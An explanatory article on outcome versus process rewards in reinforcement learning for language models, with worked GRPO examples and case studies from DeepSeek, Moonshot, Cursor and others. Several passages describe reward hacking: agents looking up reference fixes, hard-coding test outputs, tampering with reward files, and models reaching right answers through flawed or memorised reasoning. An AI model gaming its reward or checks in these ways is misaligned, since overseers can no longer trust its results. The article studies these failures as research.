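# Outcome rewards and process constraints in reinforcement learning for language models: when to add intermediate shaping

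## What are outcome rewards, process rewards and reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward the behaviour that earned higher rewards. Developers of large language models apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and it suits tasks with checkable results, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a working program. An outcome reward depends only on the final result of an attempt, while a process reward scores an intermediate step. One piece of advice to people who train these models is to reward the outcome first, and to add rules or rewards about the process only when they are needed to fix a specific failure. Whether that order is right depends on how a reward affects a model during training.

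### A bug to repair

A language model connected to a command line and a file editor can act as an agent that repairs software. It receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code, reads files, makes edits, runs commands and finally submits a changed version of the code, called a patch. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 4,455 such tasks. The agent can run the project's existing tests, but a separate set of hidden tests determines the reward. Some hidden tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed (fail-to-pass tests). Others already pass and should continue to pass, so they catch patches that break something else (pass-to-pass tests).

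An attempt, also called a "rollout" or "trajectory", is one complete try, from bug report to submitted patch. The model writes its part of the attempt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. When the model runs a command, the output is added to the text it reads next. Because the draws are random, the same bug report leads to different attempts. Xu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per bug and 64 bugs per batch, so each round of training used 512 attempts.

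The horizon of an attempt is the number of steps or turns it takes. An agent might need five turns to fix a misspelt variable and sixty to fix a fault in a module that the bug report never mentions. This number isn't fixed in advance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that the length of an attempt results from the model's own behaviour and also affects training.

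### From a score to changed behaviour

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces the training update to the direction in the model's parameters that makes a sampled token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the result was. A positive number makes the token more likely in similar situations, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

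That number is usually not the raw reward but the advantage: how much better an attempt or step scored than the average it is compared with. A success on a bug that the model always fixes carries little information, while a success on a bug that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), takes the average from other attempts at the same task. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

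$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the bug, and two of the patches pass every hidden test. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been about +2.65. If all eight had failed or all eight had passed, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

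GRPO implementations differ in how they scale rewards. Xu and colleagues used the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven rather than eight inside the square root and gives about +1.62 and −0.54. Another variant skips dividing by the standard deviation, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. With pass-or-fail rewards, these differences change the size of the push but not its sign. GRPO also clips the update to keep a single batch from moving the model too far.

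How the advantage is spread across tokens matters more for the choice between outcome and process rewards. With an outcome reward, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of an attempt. Xu and colleagues allowed responses of up to 122,880 tokens, and every token in a successful attempt would receive +1.73. If one of the two successful attempts spent its first twenty turns in the wrong file, training would make those turns more likely, along with the edit that fixed the bug. If a failed attempt found the right function on its second turn but mistyped the last edit, the good search and the mistake would both receive −0.58. The method relies on many attempts, over which useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures.

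Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on training software agents, describes the usual reward in this field as sparse and attached to the whole trajectory, and treats credit assignment as the bottleneck.

Uniform credit is a property of GRPO and its relatives, not of outcome rewards in general. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second model to estimate at every token how well the attempt will end, so it can give tokens different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end. Even in GRPO, steps shared by several attempts can receive different total credit. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to an objective that includes a step-level reward.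 For example, if three of the eight attempts open with the same command and two of those three succeed, the command's advantages add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = 2.88, which raises its probability (leaving aside a correction that GRPO makes for length). An opening shared by three failures receives only negative advantages. The outcome reward therefore provides some information about steps, but only where attempts overlap.

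### When the score comes, how fine it is, and who gives it

Discussions of rewards often run together three separate choices. A score can come at the end of an attempt or at each step. It can be pass or fail, or it can give partial credit, counting how many parts of the task the attempt met. And it can come from a program, from a model trained to score, or from a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge. The bug-repair agent could receive any of these:

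| Score | When | How fine | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all hidden tests pass, else 0 | End | Pass or fail | Program |
| Share of hidden tests that pass | End | Partial credit | Program |
| Rating of the patch from 1 to 10 | End | Graded | Prompted judge |
| Change in tests passed after each edit | Each edit | Partial credit | Program |
| Right, neutral or wrong for each action | Each step | Three levels | Trained model |

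People most often misclassify the second row. A reward with a hundred components, one for each test, is still an end-of-attempt reward if the program adds them up once, after the agent has submitted. GRPO then receives one number per attempt and spreads it evenly over the tokens, just as it does with pass or fail. Partial credit gives a near miss a higher score than a hopeless patch, but the score doesn't show which turn made the difference.

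Partial credit also requires design decisions that pass-or-fail scoring avoids. Suppose the project has 100 hidden tests, 4 of them fail-to-pass and 96 pass-to-pass. These proportions are realistic, since *SWE-MILE* (2026), which trains similar agents, reports that pass-to-pass tests typically outnumber fail-to-pass tests by one or even two orders of magnitude. An agent that submits the code untouched passes 96 tests and scores 0.96. An agent that gets three of the four failing tests to pass but breaks five others scores 0.94, less than the agent that did nothing. In their own runs with this reward, Xu and colleagues found that the average penalty for breaking tests was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. The harmonic mean of the two pass rates, one of the baselines they tested, reverses the order, giving the untouched code 0 and the partial repair about 0.84. Both formulas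 use the same tests and apply once, at the end.

A verifier is any program or model that checks whether a result is correct. Software is convenient to check because programs can be run. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists tests, coverage (how much of the code the tests exercise) and execution traces as sources for rewards. Where no program can do the checking, developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences, or prompt a language model to grade the result. Yang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of prompted judges: the order of the candidates sways them, they favour long answers, and they are unreliable on complicated facts.

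### Scoring the steps

To give the bug-repair agent process rewards, someone has to decide what counts as a step and what makes a step good. An agent's step is often a turn, such as one command or one edit, while a step in a written mathematical solution may be a line of reasoning.

A program can sometimes do the scoring. *SWE-MILE* runs the tests after every step that changes the code and computes what share of the failing tests now pass and what share of the passing tests have broken. Xu and colleagues take a snapshot of the code whenever the agent runs tests of its own, and score the snapshot as if the agent had submitted it. Suppose the snapshot scores 0.8, a later edit lowers the final patch's score to 0.3, and the other attempts in the group average 0.5. Credit based only on the final patch would give every token an advantage of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Their method gives the work up to the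 snapshot 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3 and leaves −0.2 for the turns after it. In their training data, such corrections turned a zero or negative advantage into a positive one for 23.4% of the intermediate stretches. The method required testing an average of 2.35 extra versions of the code per attempt.

Often no program can score a step, because it takes judgement to decide, for example, whether opening a certain file was sensible. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained or prompted to score intermediate steps. It might read the agent's transcript and give a high score to a search for the function named in the error message, and a low one to the deletion of an unrelated module. In the textbook's chapter on reward models, Lambert describes the traditional form, which labels each step −1 for incorrect, 0 for neutral or +1 for correct. Those labels rate the step itself and do not necessarily show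 whether the attempt is heading towards a solution.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, sort the sources of such labels into human annotation, automatic supervision and mixtures of the two. In one automatic method, the model completes a partial solution many times, and the label for the latest step reflects how many of the completions end correctly. This is much cheaper than human annotation, though Yang and colleagues cite work in which the labels were often worse than human ones. Some PRMs output a score directly, and others write a critique of the step before grading it.

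An outcome reward doesn't require a trained model, since running the tests is enough. An outcome reward model, in the sense Lambert prefers, is a trained model that predicts at every token how likely the attempt is to end in a correct answer, even though its training labels come only from final results. Other authors use the term for any trained verifier of correctness.

Step scores also change how advantages are calculated. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses a PRM to score every step of every attempt in a group, then normalises the scores together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If an attempt has three steps with normalised scores of +0.5, −1.0 and +1.2, the tokens of the first step receive +0.7, those of the second +0.2 and those of the third +1.2. Training still makes the second step slightly more likely, even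 though the PRM scored it below average, because the third step scored well.

### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding rewards to the task's own reward to guide or speed up learning. A developer might give the bug-repair agent 0.1 the first time it opens the file that contains the fault, on top of the 1 for passing all the tests. The developer hopes the agent will learn to find faults before it learns to repair them. One family, potential-based shaping, bases the added reward only on changes in a measure of progress, and has been proved to leave the best behaviour unchanged under certain conditions.

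A small bonus can have a large effect. Suppose all eight attempts fail, but four of them earn a bonus of 0.1 for opening the right file. The rewards then have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had fixed the bug and four had not. When all the attempts have the same outcome, the model learns only from the bonus, and the size of the bonus doesn't affect the advantages.

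Over-shaping is shaping so strong or so detailed that the model learns to satisfy it at the expense of the task or of generalisation. For example, an agent might reliably open the right file and then submit a careless patch. Reward hacking is the broader term for getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, and it can also happen with a pure outcome reward. The agent could look up the finished fix in the project's version history, or write code that recognises a test's inputs and returns the expected answers without fixing the bug.

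### The common kinds of process constraint

A process constraint is any rule, penalty or reward that restricts how a model may reach a result. The term is broader than "process reward". For example, a penalty for long attempts, subtracted once at the end, restricts the path without scoring individual steps. It is also not an outcome reward, because two attempts that produce identical patches can receive different scores if one is longer.

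Format rules are among the simplest. A program checks that the agent's commands parse or that the answer is in the right place, and adds or withholds reward based on the result. Length penalties vary in strictness. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers that limit each round. DAPO increases the penalty the further a response runs over its limit. Discounting has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. If a final reward of 1 shrinks by 1% for each turn after the first, a fix that takes ten turns earns about 0.91 and one that takes sixty earns about 0.55. Nearly all language model training leaves discounting off.

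Tool-use bonuses reward the model for calling a tool, or for calling it correctly. For example, the bug-repair agent might get a small bonus for running the project's tests before it submits. Step scores, which come from a PRM or from tests run after each edit, are the most detailed kind of constraint because they assign a value to every action.

By contrast, the designer can often prevent forbidden actions without using a reward. Xu and colleagues cut the agent off from the network and replaced the project's version history with a single entry so that it could not look up the reference solution. A language model's decoder can also block tokens that would break a required grammar, which guarantees well-formed output.

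A penalty may fail to discourage an action that still earns enough reward. Suppose the agent can alter the files that decide its reward, and the designer subtracts 0.2 whenever it does so. Of eight attempts, one repairs the bug and scores 1, one passes by tampering and scores 0.8, and six fail and score 0. GRPO gives the honest repair an advantage of about +1.97 and the tampering about +1.46, so both become more likely. Gating, which gives a process reward only when the outcome is also correct, would not help here because the tampering makes the outcome count as correct, but making the files read-only would prevent the tampering.

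## Why start by rewarding only the final outcome?

The argument for rewarding the outcome first combines several claims, and some of them hold up better than others.

One reason to start by rewarding only the outcome is that the outcome is what the developer wants. Someone who reports a bug wants it fixed, and opening the right file matters only because it helps fix the bug. This is a claim about aims, so no experiment can refute it, but it stops applying when the score measures something narrower than the aim. A patch can pass every hidden test and still be hard to read or expensive to produce.

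It also helps if a program can check the outcome, which is possible more often in some fields than in others. Tests and reference answers cover much of programming and mathematics. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Even in mathematics, a program that compares final answers will accept a lucky guess.

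Every extra reward term gives the model something else to exploit, partly because training raises the total reward regardless of which term the increase comes from. How much harm this does depends on the term. A model can raise its score from a learned judge by finding flaws in the judge, but it can hardly raise the share of English words in its answer without writing English. Models can exploit outcome rewards too, so leaving out the other terms reduces the opportunities for exploitation but doesn't eliminate them.

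Finally, designers may not know the best way to do a task, and a model that learns from their hand-written steps may never find a better method. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". This limit matters only if the model would otherwise have exceeded it. The concern also applies more to imitation than to rewards. A small bonus for running the tests early still lets the model succeed in some other way, but a rule that gives zero reward to any attempt without that step does not.

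The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton gave an earlier reason to distrust hand-written steps in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Drawing on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake systems built around human knowledge. David Silver and Sutton extended this idea in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect agents to learn mainly from their own interactions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world rather than a person's judgement of each action. But Sutton's 2019 argument is about the long run. He grants that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which is the relevant timescale for anyone training one model on a fixed budget.

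### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known model trained this way is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek described it in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and later in a paper by Guo and colleagues in *Nature*. The *Nature* paper's long supplement includes further tests and some failed attempts.

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned only to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked examples. Training ran for 10,400 steps of GRPO, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question. An accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer to a math problem was correct, or on how the model's code did against test cases. A format reward depended on whether the model had put its reasoning between a pair of tags. DeepSeek weighted the two rewards equally and set no requirements for the content of the reasoning.

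On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Human entrants averaged 37.8%. Taking the model's most common answer over repeated attempts raised its score to 86.7%. The model also began to check its work. In the supplement, the count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" grew five- to sevenfold during training. Checking was not rewarded directly, but it earned more accuracy reward whenever it led to more right answers. Responses also became much longer, which may account for some of the increase in these words.

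The reward doesn't account for all of the improvement. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped. The base model had also been trained on plenty of mathematics before reinforcement learning began, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek therefore repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. This result makes copying from earlier reasoning models a less likely explanation, although the model could still have drawn on human-written solutions in its training text.

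Strictly speaking, even R1-Zero had a process constraint, because its training also rewarded using the right tags. If the accuracy and format rewards are each 0 or 1, a wrong answer with the right tags gets the same total reward as a right answer without them. This effect fades as the model learns the format. Once all 16 attempts at a question use the tags, the format reward adds the same amount to each, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean.

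### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

DeepSeek did not use neural reward models to score either outcomes or steps in reasoning tasks. The team had seen language models exploit such reward models in large training runs. Retraining the reward models to counter this would also have required more computing power and complicated the process.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models (PRMs) early on. According to the supplement, steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check, since automatic labels could be poor and human labelling would not scale. DeepSeek adds that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking". PRMs were good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but in reinforcement learning the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

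This is weak evidence against PRMs. The supplement gives no scores for the PRM runs, and DeepSeek says its failures don't show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek does document reward hacking, but with a model that rated how helpful the final response was, rather than with a PRM. Over several hundred training steps, the helpfulness score rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. That is a good reason to be wary of learned judges, but it doesn't show that scoring reasoning steps is worse than scoring results.

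### Mixed languages and the reward that fixed them

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The reward did not depend on the language used, so training did not discourage the switching. The model was also poor at many things users want, scoring 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following explicit instructions, and 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark.

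For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. It then applied reinforcement learning with an extra term, the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

*DeepSeek-R1* adds this number to the rest of the reward. If we ignore the format reward and assume that a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, then on an English question, a correct solution with 70% of its words in English scores 1.7 in total, while a wrong solution entirely in English scores 1.0. A correct attempt can never score below a wrong one, but when all the attempts are correct, only the language term makes their scores differ.

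DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward to measure the reward's effect on performance. The model mixed languages more and more during training without the reward. Adding it kept language consistency stable, with comparable mathematical performance and slightly worse coding performance. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. This example follows the advice because DeepSeek added a narrow reward term to fix a visible defect and measured the term's effect. The loss in performance could be different in R1 itself, since the measurement comes from the smaller model.

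R1 then went through another round of fine-tuning and a second stage of reinforcement learning. For general requests, DeepSeek did use learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking. The helpfulness model saw only the final summary, to limit its influence on the reasoning. Guo and colleagues report scores for each stage:

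| Stage | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | CNMO 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Accuracy and format rewards | 77.9 | 88.1 | 1,444 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 1,687 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | More fine-tuning, including general tasks | 78.1 | 77.3 | 1,746 | 78.1 |
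| R1 | Reinforcement learning with rule-based and learned rewards | 79.8 | 78.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero clearly outperformed the finished R1 on CNMO, a Chinese mathematics olympiad. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (75.8% against 71.5%). These results are consistent with the idea that human examples of good reasoning hold a model back. However, each training stage changed several things at once, and DeepSeek attributes Dev1's low scores to its small number of examples.

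In another of DeepSeek's comparisons, however, imitation helped a model with 32 billion parameters more than free exploration did. A Qwen model of that size scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of large-scale reinforcement learning, while another of the same size and family scored 72.6% after being trained only to imitate solutions written by R1. Those solutions came from a stronger model rather than from people.

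### Moonshot AI's models

Moonshot AI described a similar approach in *Kimi k1.5* (2025), released the same month as DeepSeek's preprint. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training used no PRM and no second model to estimate the value of each step. The model scored 77.5% on the AIME.

Moonshot avoided step-by-step credit partly because of reward hacking, but also because it hypothesised that rewarding only the outcome teaches a model to work by trial and error. Suppose a model could take a step that leads straight to the answer, but instead makes an error, notices it and still gets the answer right. Standard credit assignment would penalise the error, while an outcome reward makes the whole sequence more likely, including the recovery. This might also reinforce the error, and Moonshot didn't test the idea separately.

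The designers' ideas about good reasoning still influenced training in other ways. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model on examples chosen to show planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration. It also removed multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions, along with any question whose answer a model could guess within eight tries without reasoning.

*Kimi k1.5* also includes a length reward, which compares each attempt with the shortest and longest attempts at the same problem. If those are 2,000 and 10,000 tokens long, the length reward for a correct answer, before weighting, is 0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong answer gets the same penalty for being long but no bonus for being short. In early experiments the length reward slowed the first phase of training, so Moonshot trained without it at first and added it later.

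For a model that searches the web over many turns, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) again used outcome rewards, together with a format penalty and a discount on correct attempts. In an attempt with $T$ steps and outcome reward $r$, step $i$ receives

$$r \times \gamma^{T-i}$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ and two searches that both find the right answer, one in 10 steps and the other in 30. The final step of each receives the full reward of 1. The first step of the short search receives $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$, and the first step of the long one $0.95^{29} \approx 0.23$. Training therefore favours openings that lead quickly to an answer, although nobody has judged whether any particular search was sensible. Restricting the discount to correct attempts also avoids an odd effect. If failures carried a negative reward, discounting would soften the penalty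 on the early steps of long failures.

Kimi-Researcher's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI encouraged tool use by writing tasks that were impossible or much slower to solve without particular tools, so it didn't need to add a bonus for tool calls.

Moonshot's next models kept the outcome reward and added others. *Kimi K2* (2025) combined verifiable rewards with the model's ratings of its own output against a rubric. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) used rule-based outcome rewards for reasoning and agent tasks, along with a reward for staying within a token budget. In addition to the verified result, language models graded qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. Moonshot gave these graders several alternative rubrics to make any single one harder to exploit.

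K2.5 has an "agent swarm", in which a main agent can delegate work to sub-agents that run in parallel. The outcome reward alone gave delayed and sparse feedback, and the main agent tended to fall back on doing everything itself. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting sub-agents. The agent could exploit that reward by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully, so the design also rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights on both added rewards shrink to zero over training, leaving only the outcome reward at the end. The swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, against 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added rewards.

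Moonshot also found that models it trained under rigid token budgets often couldn't make use of more tokens later, and cut their reasoning short on hard problems. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between training with a budget and training without one. In the budgeted phase, a correct answer that goes over the budget earns no reward, but only on problems the model already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle shortened output by 25 to 30% with a negligible effect on performance.

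### Cursor and other work from 2026

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2 model starting from Kimi K2.5's weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that covers brevity and good engineering practice as well as correctness. An attempt can run through several stretches of work, with the model writing itself a summary between them. Cursor applies the final reward to every token, including those in the summaries. A summary that drops something important therefore loses credit when the attempt fails, and no one has to grade summaries separately.

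Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It added some behaviour rewards only after watching training. At one point, the model started to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and drifted towards using the terminal for everything. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a similar problem when the company trained on feedback from its users. The model's rate of editing code fell steeply until staff noticed and changed the reward.

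Composer 2's length penalty is gentler on hard tasks than a fixed charge per token:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, going from 3 to 8 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 104 adds about 0.49. So a wasted tool call adds more to the penalty on an easy request than in the middle of a long one. Cursor also doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, because that would let small differences in behaviour dominate when every attempt is equally correct. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company kept the recipe for Composer 2.5.

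*K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a more recent report, varies the constraints by type of task. Its settings list penalties on tool calls for knowledge work, tool use and search, and none for reasoning or instruction following. For tool use and search, the penalty applies only to correct attempts. Making fewer calls doesn't raise the reward for a failed attempt, so the penalty doesn't teach the model to give up early. For knowledge work, the penalty applies to every attempt.

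### How far the recipes count as evidence

All these developers based the reward mainly on the final outcome, but none used it alone. This is evidence that starting with outcome rewards is workable, but much weaker evidence that it beats the alternatives, because none of these reports compares training with and without step rewards using the same model, data and computing budget. The language-consistency experiment comes closest to a controlled test, but it covers only one reward term on a small model.

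The successes aren't independent of one another. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls R1 "quite influential", and Composer 2 began as a Moonshot model. Laboratories also have little reason to write up failed runs that used only outcome rewards, though DeepSeek did mention some. Its early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion or more parameters.

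## What does an outcome reward fail to catch?

The advice to reward the outcome first and fix failures as they appear depends on somebody noticing the failures. People who think the process matters from the start object that the worst failures are the ones that don't lower the score. An outcome reward strengthens everything a model did in a successful attempt, including whatever the check doesn't measure. A model that reaches the right answer by a bad argument, passes the tests without doing the task, or does damage along the way gets the same score as one that did the work properly. By the time anyone looks closer, training may have reinforced the habit many times.

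The evidence for this objection is strongest for bad arguments in mathematics, where people can read the solutions and say what is wrong with them, and weakest for hidden damage, which is the most serious of the three.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both versions started from a language model with 70 billion parameters. For process supervision, they fine-tuned the model to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written. For outcome supervision, they showed it five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle.

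The two models gave the wrong final answer about equally often, on 23.5% of test problems with outcome supervision and 22.3% with process supervision. Annotators then read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly. They found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-trained model's. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model works out six masks a day, doubles the number because "there are 2 days in a day", and gets the correct answer, 12.

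The gap in reasoning errors is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both annotators objected to it, the 19.8% falls to 7.9% and the 11.4% to 4.8%. If one objection is enough, they rise to 31.7% and 18.0%. The comparison is also between imitation and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps.

Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right, and another on human judgements of whether the steps so far were right. Starting from the fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning reduced reasoning errors to 3.4% with the first reward model and 3.8% with the second. The predictions of the reward model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that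 recognising a good step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

Most of that improvement came from using the reward models to choose among 96 finished solutions, which cut reasoning errors to 4.4% and 3.5% without reinforcement learning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a better-known experiment at OpenAI, also tested choosing among finished solutions. The team collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a much harder set, and trained a PRM on them. They trained a second reward model on final answers alone. A fixed model derived from GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each test problem, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program graded the pick by its final answer. The PRM's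 score for a solution was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step can lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, but if one of them drops to 0.30, the score falls to about 0.19.

The process reward model (PRM) chose correct solutions for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, which the models could not have seen before, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. Because the two reward models had been trained on different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison at a smaller scale with matched data, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every dataset size.

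Lightman and colleagues used step rewards only to select solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them, so the result doesn't prove that step rewards train better models. A selector only has to rank solutions that a model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model in response to the score, and the model can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. DeepSeek later found PRMs good at ranking answers but hardly worth the extra computation in training, which fits this distinction. Lightman and colleagues' experiment also graded only final answers, so it doesn't show how often the chosen solutions contained bad reasoning.

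### Miracle steps

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then examined the reasoning behind its correct answers and sorted 131 flaws into six types. Sometimes the model tested a rule on the first few numbers and declared it true for all of them. Sometimes it divided by $x$ without checking that $x$ wasn't zero. A numerical coincidence is a flaw like canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the derivation wanders or breaks down, and then the correct expression appears without justification.

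Miracle steps seem to come from recalling the answer. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. This was true for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had memorised answers from its training text, but they note the link is only a correlation.

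They then replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. A second small model assigned the score using a rubric written for that problem. They counted a 2024 AIME problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both the right answer and sound reasoning, and the share of solved problems rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, although harmless slips rose from 67 to 118 as solutions became more detailed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the small model, and judged the final results. People who checked its judging found no bias, but some of the gain may have come from a stronger teacher rather than from attention to process.

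Larger models had the same fault to a lesser degree. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. On these, GPT-5 gave flawed solutions in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. They chose the questions because they were likely to trip models up, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Both models also date from 2025.

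### Does an outcome reward favour sound reasoning anyway?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it does, on average. Their proof covers GRPO with large groups of attempts. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantages are

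$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, and training makes sound reasoning more common.

Suppose that 20% of attempts reason soundly and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest have flawed reasoning and succeed 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.42 and $\sigma$ is about 0.49, so sound attempts have an average advantage of +0.97 and flawed ones −0.24. However, every successful attempt gets +1.18 whether its reasoning is sound or flawed, and 57% of the right answers come from flawed reasoning.

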